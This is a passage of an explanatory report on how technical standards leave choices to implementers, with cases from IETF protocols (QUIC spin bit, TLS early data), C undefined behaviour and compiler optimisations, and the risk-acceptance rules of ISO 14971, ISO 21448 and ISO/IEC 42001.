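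| Reply of the wrong length | 4 |

The checksum is a number that lets the receiver detect damaged data. Postel wrote that it covers the "ICMP message starting with the ICMP Type", which specifies where the range starts but not where it ends. The students came up with seven different ranges. Some covered only part of the header, some included the data after it, and some used a fixed number of bytes. Another sentence allows an identifier to be zero but doesn't make clear whether it applies to the sender or the receiver.

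SAGE translates a specification's sentences into logical statements and flags any sentence that yields several statements or none. It found five ambiguous and six under-specified passages in the ICMP text. After the researchers clarified these passages, SAGE generated code that worked with Linux.

Students aren't professional programmers, and a course assignment doesn't get years of testing against other products. Still, each student picked a range for the checksum, probably without realising that other readings existed. Writers who leave a question open on purpose can prevent this by stating that it is open.

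### The spin bit, an option that mostly helps somebody else

QUIC, a protocol that carries much of today's web traffic, encrypts most of the control information that the older TCP sends unencrypted. This protects users, but network operators had relied on that information to locate delays. Some operators wanted a replacement, while others in the working group worried about privacy, because a message's round-trip time roughly indicates how far away a user is and can reveal a hidden relay.

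The compromise was a single unencrypted bit, the "spin bit". The server copies the value it last received, and the client sends back the opposite. The bit therefore flips about once per round trip, and anyone watching the traffic can estimate the delay by timing the flips.

RFC 9000, the QUIC specification edited by Jana Iyengar and Martin Thomson, made the spin bit OPTIONAL in 2021 but set requirements for its use. Administrators MUST be able to turn it off. Even an endpoint that supports it MUST disable it for at least one in every 16 network paths or connection identifiers, chosen at random. Some connections on the network therefore always lack a working spin bit, so people who turn it off for privacy don't stand out. An endpoint that has disabled the bit MUST ignore the value it receives, so endpoints that use the bit can communicate with those that don't.

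Two years later, Ike Kunze, Constantin Sander and Klaus Wehrle examined more than 200 million web domains for *Does It Spin?* and found the spin bit in use on about 10% of those that supported QUIC. Counted by server address, the share was about 50% for the older type of address (IPv4) and 60% for the newer (IPv6). Many medium-sized providers implemented the bit, but most of the largest cloud companies did not. The share of domains was lower because these few companies host so many of them that their decisions determined whether most websites used it.

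Where the bit was in use, its estimates of the delay were accurate for 30.5% of connections and far too high for another 51.7%. The study measured servers, so it doesn't show how many browsers use the bit, and a server has no changes to copy if the browser never flips it.

Low adoption is unsurprising when the server's owner does the work and a network operator gets most of the benefit. It did little harm, because operators lost some measurements but nobody's connection failed or became less private. The working group had identified what could go wrong with the option and set requirements to address it. OAuth's "state" was a weaker arrangement, since a site that left it out without another defence exposed its users to attack.

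### TLS early data: forbidden until somebody defines safe use

TLS 1.3, which the IETF published as RFC 8446 in August 2018, contains one of the clearest examples of a deferral with a prohibitive default. Normally, a browser and a server exchange messages to agree on fresh encryption keys before the browser sends its request. When a browser returns to a server it has visited recently, TLS 1.3 lets it send the request in its first message. This feature, called "early data", saves one round trip, perhaps a tenth of a second on a long-distance connection.

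The saving creates an opening for a replay attack. Suppose a customer uses a phone to transfer £100 from a bank account:

1. On an earlier visit, the bank's server gave the phone a "ticket", which contains or points to a secret that they now share.
2. The phone encrypts the transfer request with a key based on that secret and sends it as early data, together with the ticket.
3. An attacker on the network copies the message. The attacker can't read or alter it.
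4. The bank's server decrypts the request and transfers £100.
5. The attacker sends the copy to another of the bank's servers. That server also accepts the ticket, doesn't know that the first has handled the request, and transfers another £100.

In a full handshake, the server contributes a new random value to the keys, so a copied request won't work on another connection. The client sends early data before the server contributes this value, so early data lacks that protection.

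Servers can remember recent messages and reject duplicates, but sharing that memory instantly among data centres on several continents is difficult. Eric Rescorla, the editor of RFC 8446, set a minimum requirement that each server instance accept the same early data at most once. If the bank runs 50 instances, it could still accept the same transfer 50 times. An attacker can also block the server's reply so that the phone sends the request again on a new connection, which makes the duplicate a genuine message from the phone.

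The working group could not make early data safe for every use. Repeating a request for a newspaper's front page does no harm, but repeating a bank transfer does, and TLS carries the data without interpreting it. So the group left people who know the application to decide which requests are safe. Application protocols MUST NOT use early data without a profile that defines its use. The profile has to identify the safe messages and explain what happens when a server refuses early data. Rescorla also required TLS software to keep the feature off unless the application requests it.

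The profile for HTTP, the protocol of the web, appeared a month later as RFC 8470, written by Martin Thomson, Mark Nottingham and Willy Tarreau, the creator of the HAProxy server software. It allows browsers to send early data only with "safe" requests, such as GET, which asks for a page and is not supposed to change anything. The transfer in the example would have to wait for the full handshake.

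They also set rules for intermediaries, such as content networks, which receive requests near the user and pass them to the website's own server. An intermediary that forwards a request before the handshake is complete has to label it "Early-Data: 1". To avoid the risk, the website can answer with a new error code, 425 (Too Early), and the browser tries again after the handshake. An intermediary shouldn't forward a request early unless the website is known to support the label.

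Implementers were mostly cautious. The web server nginx added support for early data in 2018 but left it off by default, and its documentation warns about replay and shows how to pass the label on. HAProxy also has it off by default. Cloudflare, a large content network, introduced early data in March 2017, when TLS 1.3 was still a draft. It accepted early data only for GET requests without parameters in the web address, which was stricter than the later profile.

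Other uses had to wait longer for a profile. The one for DNS over QUIC, which encrypts internet address lookups, came in 2022 and permits early data for only two kinds of message.

The short wait for the HTTP profile doesn't prove that the ban worked, because Thomson and others had started writing the profile in 2017, alongside TLS 1.3. But the ban made a profile necessary, which gave the companies that most wanted faster web pages a reason to help write one. OAuth's developers could launch their products without the missing profiles, so they had much less reason to hurry.

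The ban has limits because TLS software cannot check whether a profile exists, and an administrator can switch early data on in nginx with one line and forget to pass on the label. The HTTP profile also depends on GET requests being harmless, which they aren't on a badly built site where following a link deletes a record. The website's developer still has to know which requests are safe to repeat, although a developer who does nothing is protected.

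### The argument over SHOULD

In March 2025, two months after RFC 9700, the IESG advised writers not to use SHOULD merely to avoid committing to a MUST, or to express a preference. It said that MAY or no key word is probably better if a choice doesn't affect interoperability, and that writers who use SHOULD to accommodate older products should say so. For those cases, it suggests requiring new implementations to work the new way and recommending that they also accept the old way for some time.

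In his July 2025 draft, Martin Thomson, who edited the QUIC specification and helped write the HTTP profile, counted key words in the 644 documents after RFC 9000 that cite the IETF's definitions. He found 17,327 uses of MUST, 810 of SHALL and 490 of REQUIRED. Because all three mean the same thing, he saw no need for SHALL or REQUIRED.

He considers MAY redundant as well, because an option for one party always creates a duty for the others. If a message may contain a certain field, every recipient has to handle messages with and without it. The spin bit is an example, since an endpoint that doesn't use it has to ignore it.

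He mainly criticises SHOULD, which he says often covers "deliberate ambiguity" where a group could not agree. He proposes that writers define the preferred behaviour and the conditions under which an implementer may depart from it. The draft had no official standing and was due to expire in January 2026.

The following month, a discussion on an IETF mailing list included a defence of the existing words, though it didn't mention Thomson's draft. Huitema (2025) argues in *Re: Question about BCP 14 / RFC 8174* that SHOULD effectively means "MUST UNLESS", with the exception usually left unstated. If a product violates a MUST, other products may refuse to communicate with it, and its developer has to fix it. But if it ignores a SHOULD, a product that refuses to communicate with it is at fault.

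Huitema agrees with Thomson that writers should list the exceptions they know about, but they disagree about the exceptions nobody has thought of yet. Huitema would keep SHOULD for those cases, as long as the writers also explain what to do when the other side doesn't follow the recommendation. Too many MUSTs cause failures when somebody has a good reason to break the rule, while too many exceptions let products behave more and more differently.

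Carsten Bormann, another participant, had asked a language model to find recommendations without stated exceptions. One that it found was in a paragraph that explained the consequences perfectly well, which made him doubt whether the IETF should prescribe fixed wording. Carpenter (2025) replied that the definitions are as clear as they reasonably can be, and that everyone who handles a draft should watch for unexplained SHOULDs and over-zealous MUSTs.

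OAuth's recommendation on encryption would have passed that inspection, because Hardt gave both the reason for it and the danger of ignoring it. But he included nothing that would eventually end the leeway it gave implementers. If he had written that clients MUST use TLS unless they cannot obtain a certificate, the exception would have narrowed once certificates were free, without a revision to the document.

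## What did compilers do with behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined?

OAuth's recommendations at least showed developers what the writers preferred, but the C standard sets no requirement at all for certain mistakes in a program. Compiler developers used that freedom to make programs faster, and their optimizations sometimes removed security checks that programmers had written.

C dates from the early 1970s, and programmers still use it for operating systems, databases and the software inside cars. A compiler, such as gcc or Clang, translates a C program into instructions for a particular processor. ISO publishes the C standard, and a committee called WG14 maintains it. The implementers in this case are compiler developers, and the programmers who use their compilers have to accept their choices.

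### Three grades of unsettled behaviour

The standard sorts most of what it leaves unsettled into three grades.

| Grade | What the compiler's developers have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation-defined | Choose an answer and document it | The number of bits in a byte |
| Unspecified | Choose an answer, without having to document it | Which of two functions runs first in `f() + g()` |
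| Undefined | Nothing | Adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store |

For implementation-defined behaviour, implementers choose what happens and must document their choice, much like ISO's rule about nameplates. For unspecified behaviour, they don't have to document it, and the result can change even when the same program repeats the operation, according to *Undefined behavior*, a page of an online C reference.

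The C standard defines undefined behaviour as behaviour for which it "imposes no requirements", according to WG14's *Undefined Behavior*, a guide for programmers. A note gives a range of possible outcomes: the compiler may ignore the situation "with unpredictable results", do something documented that suits the machine, or stop with an error message.

The committee gave its reasons in *Rationale for International Standard* (1999), which accompanied the C99 revision. It wanted compilers to differ so that they could compete on quality and offer popular extensions without becoming non-conforming. It generally chose "implementation-defined" where programmers could make use of knowing the compiler's choice. Undefined behaviour gave compiler developers "license not to catch certain program errors that are difficult to diagnose". The committee also listed proverbs that it thought captured the spirit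 of C, including "Trust the programmer" and "Make it fast, even if it is not guaranteed to be portable".

The C standard also leaves some behaviour undefined because processors differ. Shifting the 32-bit number 1 left by 32 binary places gives 0 on ARM processors and 1 on Intel's x86 processors. If the standard required 0, an x86 compiler would have to add a check to every shift it couldn't prove harmless.

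### How a compiler deletes a safety check

A pointer holds the address of something in memory, and a null pointer points to nothing. Following a null pointer is undefined behaviour. In 2009, the part of the Linux kernel that handles virtual network devices contained these lines, in which `tun` is a pointer:

```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

Line 1 copies the field `sk` from the object that `tun` points to. Line 2 tests whether `tun` is null. If it is, line 3 returns an error.

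The programmer had mistakenly tested the pointer after first using it. If the compiler had translated the code literally, this would have been a minor bug. The kernel normally forbids access to address zero, so a null `tun` would make line 1 fail and the kernel would end the process. If an attacker had placed memory at address zero, line 1 would succeed, but the test on line 2 would still detect the null pointer.

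Gcc didn't translate the lines literally. Its optimiser, the part that makes programs faster, worked through them roughly as follows:

1. Line 1 follows `tun`.
2. If `tun` is null, line 1 has undefined behaviour, so the standard no longer requires anything of the program, including on lines 2 and 3.
3. If `tun` is not null, the test on line 2 fails and line 3 never runs.
4. Lines 2 and 3 therefore make no difference in any case that the standard covers, and gcc can delete them.

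With the test gone, an attacker who placed data at address zero could make the kernel continue and write to an address derived from that data. *CVE-2009-1897 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records that local users could gain privileges this way in kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1. The entry applies only to kernels built without the gcc option `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, which makes gcc keep such tests.

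The kernel's developers corrected the order of the lines and, in July 2009, added the option to the kernel's standard build settings. This settled the question for the kernel but left the C standard unchanged. Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013) noted in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* that gcc had no option of this kind for shifts or division, and that other compilers might not support gcc's options or might interpret them differently.

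### How much code was at risk?

Wang and colleagues at MIT built a tool called STACK to find code that a compiler could delete in this way. STACK optimises a program twice, first without taking advantage of undefined behaviour and then assuming that the program never triggers any. Code that it can remove or simplify only in the second pass is "unstable", because whether a compiler leaves it intact depends on how far that compiler exploits undefined behaviour.

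Between July 2012 and March 2013, the researchers ran STACK on operating systems, databases and other widely used software, and reported what they found to the developers, who confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs. The researchers also checked the 8,575 packages in the Debian Wheezy version of Linux that contained C or C++ code. STACK reported unstable code in 3,471 of them, or 40%.

That doesn't mean that 40% of the packages had security holes. The results for the Postgres database show how mixed the reports were:

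| STACK's reports on Postgres | Number |
|---|---|
| Bugs that developers fixed after seeing how to crash the server | 9 |
| Checks that Intel's and PathScale's compilers deleted | 29 |
| "Time bombs", which no compiler in the survey deleted yet | 26 |
| Redundant code that needed no fix | 4 |

In Kerberos, a system for secure logins, all 11 reports were genuine, and attackers could exploit one of the bugs remotely. STACK missed three of ten known examples from real systems, so the true share of packages with unstable code could be higher than 40%.

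The time bombs matter because compilers change. Wang and colleagues tested six typical safety checks on versions of gcc from different years.

| gcc version | Year | Checks deleted, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 2.95.3 | 2001 | 1 |
| 3.4.6 | 2006 | 2 |
| 4.2.1 | 2007 | 3 |
| 4.8.1 | 2013 | 5 |

All six relied on behaviour that the standard had always left undefined. A check that worked when a programmer tested it in 2001 could disappear years later when somebody recompiled the same code. The committee had a principle against "quiet changes", which make a working program behave differently without notice, but it applied this to its own revisions and not to compilers.

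Other compilers deleted checks as gcc did. The researchers tested 12 compilers, ten of them commercial, and every one deleted at least one of the six checks. Some did so even at their lowest optimisation setting, so programmers couldn't rely on turning optimisation down to preserve the checks.

### How much speed do compilers gain?

Compiler developers defend these optimisations mainly because they make programs faster, and the gain is large in some pieces of code. *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu and Lopes, 2025) gives the example of a loop that fills a list. Its counter has 32 bits, while memory addresses on a modern computer have 64, so the processor has to convert the counter on every pass. Because overflow is undefined, the compiler can assume that the counter never wraps round and use a 64-bit counter from the start. This makes the loop up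 to 40% faster on some processors.

To study the effect on whole programs, Popescu and Lopes modified LLVM, the compiler framework that Clang uses, so that they could switch off 18 ways of exploiting undefined behaviour, one at a time or all together. They ran 129 performance tests on 24 programs, using Intel, AMD and ARM processors, and treated any change within 2% as noise.

Programs slowed only slightly on average. They slowed less on Intel and AMD processors than on ARM processors, because Intel and AMD processors can more easily run a few extra instructions without taking longer. Switching off all exploitation of undefined behaviour at once had the worst overall effect. But ARM programs ran faster on average with exploitation switched off if the researchers also used link-time optimisation, which lets a compiler examine a whole program instead of one file at a time.

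Some programs did slow down. Simdjson, which reads JSON data, lost 13% of its performance with either of two settings, though link-time optimisation recovered the loss. Of 12 large performance changes that the researchers analysed in detail, only two were slowdowns that standard compiler techniques couldn't reverse. One was a 3% loss in the SQLite database. The other was a 4% loss in simdjson, caused by disabling a feature that lets programmers explicitly promise the compiler that a condition holds. Relying on such a promise is much easier to defend than relying on one that the compiler infers from a mistake.

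Most of the settings in the study only stop the compiler from drawing conclusions from undefined behaviour, and a program that follows a bad pointer still follows it. Adding protection slows programs more. Popescu and Lopes cite estimates that giving every local variable a starting value slows the Linux kernel by 4% and one set of test programs by 13%. The study therefore doesn't show that C could be made safe with almost no loss of speed. Popescu and Lopes also tested only one compiler and think they probably missed some ways in which it exploits undefined behaviour. Still, their results weaken the case for deleting a programmer's safety check to gain speed.

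### Did compiler developers misuse the freedom?

Compiler developers reply that they do what the standard permits and that programmers should fix their broken code. Programs also contain many redundant null checks, for instance when one function tests a pointer and then calls another that tests it again. Deleting these is useful, but a compiler can't easily tell which checks the programmer would want to keep. The C FAQ, a long-running collection of answers for programmers, defends the standard's "deliberate imprecision" on the grounds that it spares all programs the extra code needed to handle unreasonable cases.

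Victor Yodaiken, who created a real-time version of Linux, thinks compiler developers misread the standard. In *undefined behavior in c is a reading error* (Yodaiken, 2021), he contrasts the committee's limited permission not to catch certain errors with what he calls the "destructive prevailing interpretation". An earlier post, *undefined behavior and the purpose of c* (Yodaiken, 2018), points out that C99 changed the standard's wording. The 1989 standard described the range of "permissible" undefined behaviour, from ignoring the situation to stopping the program, which suggests a limit. C99 replaced "permissible" with "possible" and moved the sentence into a note, which can't contain requirements in an ISO standard.

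Yodaiken makes a good case about the original purpose. The licence described in the *Rationale* would have covered a compiler that failed to detect the null `tun` and left the next two lines alone. Gcc went from not having to detect an error to assuming that the error never happens, a step that the committee's explanation of undefined behaviour doesn't mention.

The standard's wording supports his argument less. Even the range of behaviour permitted by the 1989 standard included ignoring the situation with unpredictable results, and a compiler developer could say that gcc did exactly this. The committee had also said that it wanted to avoid interfering with compilers' ability to produce efficient code.

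The two camps agree more about the danger of undefined behaviour than about who should remove it. In *C STANDARD UNDEFINED BEHAVIOR VERSUS WITTGENSTEIN* (2018), Yodaiken quotes Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, as saying that many reasonable-looking things in C are undefined and that this is a common source of bugs. Lattner's remedy was moving to newer languages. Wang and colleagues suggested that a compiler could warn programmers before it deletes a surprising check, or replace a faulty overflow check with a fast one that works. Compiler developers could do either without waiting for the committee or breaking the standard.

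### Coding rules for programmers

Organisations that write safety-critical software have long restricted their own programmers. The MISRA C rules, first published by a British motor-industry consortium in 1998, are now common in cars, aircraft and medical devices. Under these rules, programmers must avoid undefined behaviour and any unspecified behaviour that MISRA considers critical. They may rely on implementation-defined behaviour, but must document and understand it wherever it affects the program's output.

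MISRA classes its ban on undefined behaviour as a "required" rule, so a project that breaks it can still claim compliance if it records a formal deviation with its reasons. The IETF's SHOULD doesn't require such a record.

*CC. Undefined Behavior*, part of a secure coding standard from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, matches the undefined behaviours listed in the C standard with coding rules. Both the C standard and the coding rules leave programmers to avoid undefined behaviour, and no tool can find every violation.

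### Erroneous behaviour in C++26

C++ inherited much of its undefined behaviour from C, but a separate ISO committee maintains the C++ standard. That committee has now created a category called "erroneous behaviour" for a common mistake.

Suppose a programmer creates a local variable, forgets to give it a value, and then prints it. Until now this was undefined, and the variable often contained whatever the program had last stored in that part of memory, which might be part of a password. Under the change that Köppe (2024) proposed in *Erroneous behaviour for uninitialized reads*, the compiler has to give the variable a value that doesn't depend on what the program did earlier. Reading the variable is still a mistake, so the compiler may issue a warning or stop the program, but it can no longer assume that the mistake never happens.

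The committee could have declared that uninitialised variables start at zero. Programmers might then have relied on the zero, and tools couldn't have reported a forgotten value as an error. In an earlier version, Köppe (2023) had explained that the new category of behaviour makes it possible to discuss "buggy" code formally. Programmers who need maximum speed can opt out for a particular variable, which restores the old risk for that variable. Some cases can still end in undefined behaviour, for example when the value isn't valid for the variable's type.

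Jelinek (2025) added the change to gcc in October 2025, turning on something close to automatic zeroing when programmers compile for C++26. Sutter (2026) reported in *C++26 is done!* that the committee finished technical work on C++26 in March 2026, and ISS, Serbia's standards body, lists a 12-week ballot on the draft starting 31 July. The committee has also begun work on C++29. Weller (2026) writes in *One of the best C++29 features is already available?* that one of the first additions is an annex meant to list and name every known case of explicitly undefined behaviour in the language.

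### What the C committee has removed so far

C has had such a list for decades, and WG14 is now shortening it for the next edition of the standard, C2Y. In *Ghosts and Demons* (2026), committee member Martin Uecker goes through the 221 entries in the current list and a few that it omits. By August 2026, the committee had voted to remove the undefined behaviour from 45 items, up from 26 in February 2025.

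Many of the 45 cases were easy to settle. For instance, until the committee changed the rule, a source file had undefined behaviour if its last line didn't end with a newline character. Others needed a rule requiring compilers to report a mistake, such as a name that starts with a digit.

Harder cases take longer to resolve because a change could break existing programs. C lets programmers treat a piece of fixed text, such as "hello", as alterable, but the behaviour is undefined if a program tries to alter it. Uecker proposed making such text read-only so that compilers could catch the mistake. WG14's *Draft Minutes for August 17* (2026) record that one member worried about making the change so late in the cycle, and another feared that it would break more code than people realised. In a straw poll, 16 people supported pursuing the idea for C2Y, two opposed it and eight abstained.

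Memory errors are harder still. Uecker explains that compilers can't efficiently detect many of them without making new code incompatible with already compiled programs, so he expects those cases to need new annotations or an optional memory-safe mode. Following a null pointer is easier to catch, and he proposes that the program stop when it happens. As of August 2026, the committee hadn't adopted that change, so the mistake in the 2009 kernel code was still undefined behaviour in the C2Y draft.

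## What happens when an ISO safety standard lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable?

The C standard requires nothing of compiler developers when a program contains certain mistakes, whereas ISO's risk management standards require a manufacturer to look for hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them and keep records. But they let the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable. That level is a delegated value, like the file size in the AI agent example, and it determines when the manufacturer may stop making the product safer.

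### ISO 14971 and the risk matrix

ISO 14971 covers medical devices of every kind, including software. It defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Put simply, the manufacturer has to do the following:

1. Top management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable.
2. For each device, the manufacturer writes specific criteria into a risk management plan.
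3. It identifies the hazards and estimates the probability and severity of the harm they could cause.
4. It compares each risk with the criteria.
5. It reduces the unacceptable risks, preferably through a safer design, otherwise through protective measures such as alarms, and finally through warnings and instructions.
6. It judges all the remaining risks together, and keeps collecting information once the device is on sale.

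The current edition, which the United States adopted word for word as AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), requires "objective criteria" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The previous edition stated explicitly that this decision "is left to the manufacturer".

Manufacturers usually express their criteria as a matrix, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers. Here is one that an imaginary maker of infusion pumps might use.

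| Probability of harm per treatment | Minor injury | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Reduce | Reduce | Reduce |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | Accept | Reduce | Reduce |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | Accept | Accept | Reduce |

Suppose the pump gives an overdose that seriously injures one patient in every 50,000 treatments. That puts it in the bottom row, so the risk is acceptable. If the manufacturer had drawn the lowest boundary at 1 in 100,000 instead, the same pump would be in the middle row and the manufacturer would have to improve it. At a million treatments a year, the fault would injure 20 people annually. Both matrices are objective and ISO 14971 allows either, so whether the manufacturer may leave the fault in place depends on which boundary it chose.

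### Should the manufacturer make this choice?

The best argument for letting the manufacturer set the acceptable level of risk is that devices differ. A 1 in 50,000 chance of serious injury would be unacceptable for a thermometer but very good for an artificial heart. The manufacturer also knows its product best. It has the failure data and the complaints, and it can tell whether a safer valve would make a pump too slow in an emergency.

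The standard's introduction adds that people value risks differently, depending on factors like their culture, their health and whether they chose to be exposed. It lists doctors, healthcare organisations, governments, industry, patients and the public as stakeholders. Their differing views are a good reason not to set one acceptable level of risk for every device, but they don't explain why the manufacturer should choose for everyone else.

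A manufacturer can profit from a lenient criterion. If redesigning the pump would cost £3 million, setting the boundary at 1 in 10,000 saves the manufacturer that amount. Lawsuits, recalls and a damaged reputation can offset the saving, but only if someone traces the injuries to the pump.

Manufacturers also help to write the rules. Most members of the US working group that put forward the 2019 edition for adoption came from device makers and consultancies, according to the membership list published by AAMI. One of the group's two co-chairs worked for the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator, but the list includes no patient organisation.

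Aircraft makers, by contrast, have to show that they meet a set limit on risk and can't choose a looser one. For failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely, the limit cited in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) is fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Medical devices are too varied for a single figure like that, but some standards for particular types of device prescribe specific protections.

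### How European law took back part of the decision

If a manufacturer follows a "harmonised" standard, European authorities presume that its device meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In November 2010 the European Commission formally objected to several of these standards, including the European edition of ISO 14971. *Medical devices* (2012), from the European standards body CEN, kept ISO 14971's requirements unchanged but added annexes listing seven "content deviations" between the standard and the EU's medical device directives. Five of these directly limited the manufacturer's discretion.

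| Question | ISO 14971 (2007) | EU directives, according to the 2012 annexes |
|---|---|---|
| May the manufacturer disregard negligible risks? | Yes | No |
| May it apply its own threshold of acceptability? | Yes | Not before reducing all risks as far as possible and weighing them against the benefit |
| May cost limit how far it reduces a risk? | To some extent | No |
| When does it have to weigh risks against the medical benefit? | At most when a risk exceeds its threshold | Always |
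| May it stop once one safety measure has made a risk acceptable? | Apparently | Only if further measures wouldn't improve safety |

So the maker of the infusion pump could no longer stop reducing a risk just because its matrix rated the risk acceptable. If a clamp would prevent half of the overdoses, the maker had to add it, even though one injury in 50,000 treatments was below its threshold.

But a manufacturer can nearly always make a device a little safer, and the directives set no limit on "as far as possible". In Europe, organisations called notified bodies check riskier devices before they go on sale. Some of these bodies and several trade associations proposed a solution in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). Twelve of the 18 people who wrote it represented manufacturers or their associations.

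The paper proposed that the manufacturer choose an "end-point" for reducing risk and document it. The end-point could come from a recognised standard for that type of device or, if there was none, from the manufacturer's own criteria. A risk would need no reduction if death or a serious deterioration in health was "unlikely to occur", but the paper didn't define "unlikely". The proposal would have given manufacturers back much of the discretion that the annexes had removed.

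The group also objected to the ban on considering cost, and on this point it had a good legal argument. The preamble to the main directive says that its requirements must take account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". The group warned that limitless risk reduction could make devices unaffordable for many patients. Its paper contained instructions for the notified bodies' own auditors, but the Commission never accepted it.

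The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which replaced the directives, settled part of the argument. It defines reducing a risk as far as possible as reducing it "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". The pump maker therefore doesn't have to cut the maximum dose if that would leave some patients in severe pain, but it does have to fit a clamp that works without making the treatment worse. The definition doesn't mention cost, and the Johner Institute advises manufacturers that they must not take economic considerations into account.

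The regulation also requires the manufacturer to reduce risks until the remainder is "judged acceptable", again without giving a number. A sample policy from Medical Device HQ, a training company, combines the two tests by requiring the manufacturer to reduce each risk as far as possible and also bring it below the limit in the matrix. The manufacturer still defines the matrix, but must make any available improvement even if the matrix is lenient.

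CEN published new annexes in December 2021. According to BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*, the manufacturer's policy must now ensure that its criteria for acceptable risk comply with the regulation's safety requirements, though the standard's text remains identical to ISO's. The European Commission (2022) then added the standard to its harmonised list for in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests. A company that sells only outside Europe can follow the same standard without this restriction, unless its own country's law imposes a similar one.

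### ISO 21448: cars that are dangerous without a fault

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers faults such as a failed chip. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise even when every part works as designed. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and stop the car on a motorway.

The aim is the absence of "unreasonable risk". ISO's vehicle standards define this as risk that is unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts", a phrase that no engineer can test. The developer has to turn it into something measurable:

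1. It describes what the system should do and where it should work.
2. It identifies how the system could cause harm, and sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of crashes.
3. It looks for conditions that could trigger the harm, such as low sun shining into a camera, and improves the system.
4. It sets a validation target, meaning how much evidence it needs to conclude that the criterion is met.
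5. It tests the system in dangerous situations it knows about and searches for ones it doesn't, then decides whether to release it and monitors it on the road.

The developer chooses both the criterion and the target. Suppose it accepts at most one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers. If deaths happen at random at a steady rate *r*, the probability of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, the developer needs enough miles without a death to bring this probability down to 5% when *r* equals the limit, which takes about 300 million miles. Accepting 80% confidence reduces this to 161 million miles, almost halving the testing without changing the limit on deaths.

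Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the research organisation RAND made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* using a slightly higher death rate and got 275 million miles. They pointed out that a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need over a decade to drive that far. Developers therefore rely heavily on simulations and on less severe events, so they have more choices to make.

### How Waymo decides that a driverless car is safe enough

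Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published more about these choices than most developers. Its paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) adopts the absence of unreasonable risk as the goal.

One of Waymo's acceptance criteria concerns emergencies that other road users cause. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes how the company simulates these emergencies and compares its software with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. Few people drive like that all the time, so the model is a stricter benchmark than an average driver.

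In a related study, Waymo researchers reconstructed 16 situations based on fatal crashes in Arizona and put their software in the place of the driver who had to react. The attentive human model avoided 10 of the 16 collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 12. The real drivers had avoided none, so software that avoided a single collision would have passed if Waymo had chosen "better than the drivers involved" as its criterion.

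According to crash data Waymo has since published, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, than human drivers would be expected to have on the same kinds of road (Kusano et al., 2025). This is good evidence that Waymo's criteria were not reckless, but it came after the decisions to release the software, and the distance is still too short to conclude much about deaths alone.

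Critics object to the kind of criterion used as much as to the level of risk it allows. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that better average safety is not enough, because a system could save lives overall while killing more pedestrians. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the legal scholar William Widen argue that the industry's definitions of safety should also include legal and ethical constraints.

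A 2025 episode in Austin, Texas, supports them. The school district reported about 20 cases in which Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses stopped for children. Nobody was hurt, so these cases wouldn't appear in a count of injuries. Waymo recalled the software that December.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò et al., 2025) sets out the criteria for approving a software release, including some on traffic rules and interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, and explains how a company should make the decision. Waymo hasn't published most of the numerical limits it uses, so outsiders can argue about whether it measures the right things, but they mostly can't check how strict it is.

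### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Such standards govern how an organisation runs its processes. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management is only one component of them.

The organisation sets its own criteria for which AI risks are acceptable. It assesses its risks, decides what to do about them, and compares its chosen measures with 38 controls listed in an annex, on subjects such as data quality and the reporting of concerns. It may leave controls out, but it must justify every inclusion and exclusion in a "statement of applicability". A company that only uses other firms' models could reasonably exclude some controls on training data, while one that trains its own would need a much better reason to do so.

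A certificate means that an auditor found the management system to meet the standard within a stated scope. The certificate that Amazon's cloud business announced in November 2024, for example, covered four named services. A certificate doesn't mean that the auditor tested the AI models or would have accepted the same risks, so two companies can hold the same certificate even if one tolerates ten times as much risk as the other.

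Little is known about how certified organisations use this freedom. They rarely publish their risk criteria or statements of applicability, so outsiders cannot compare many of them. The nearest evidence comes from ISO 14001, an older environmental management standard that also lets organisations choose their own targets. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that the certified ones reduced their air pollution more than the others, even after allowing for their earlier records. Requiring a process may therefore help even when the standard leaves the target open. But regulators already measured and limited those facilities' pollution, whereas many of the risks from AI have no comparable measure.

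By June 2026, ISO had published its rules for the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, but its guidance on implementing the standard was still at an early stage. A certificate doesn't establish that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a paper from April 2026, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover all the quality management that the Act requires.

### The provisional documents on AI in safety functions

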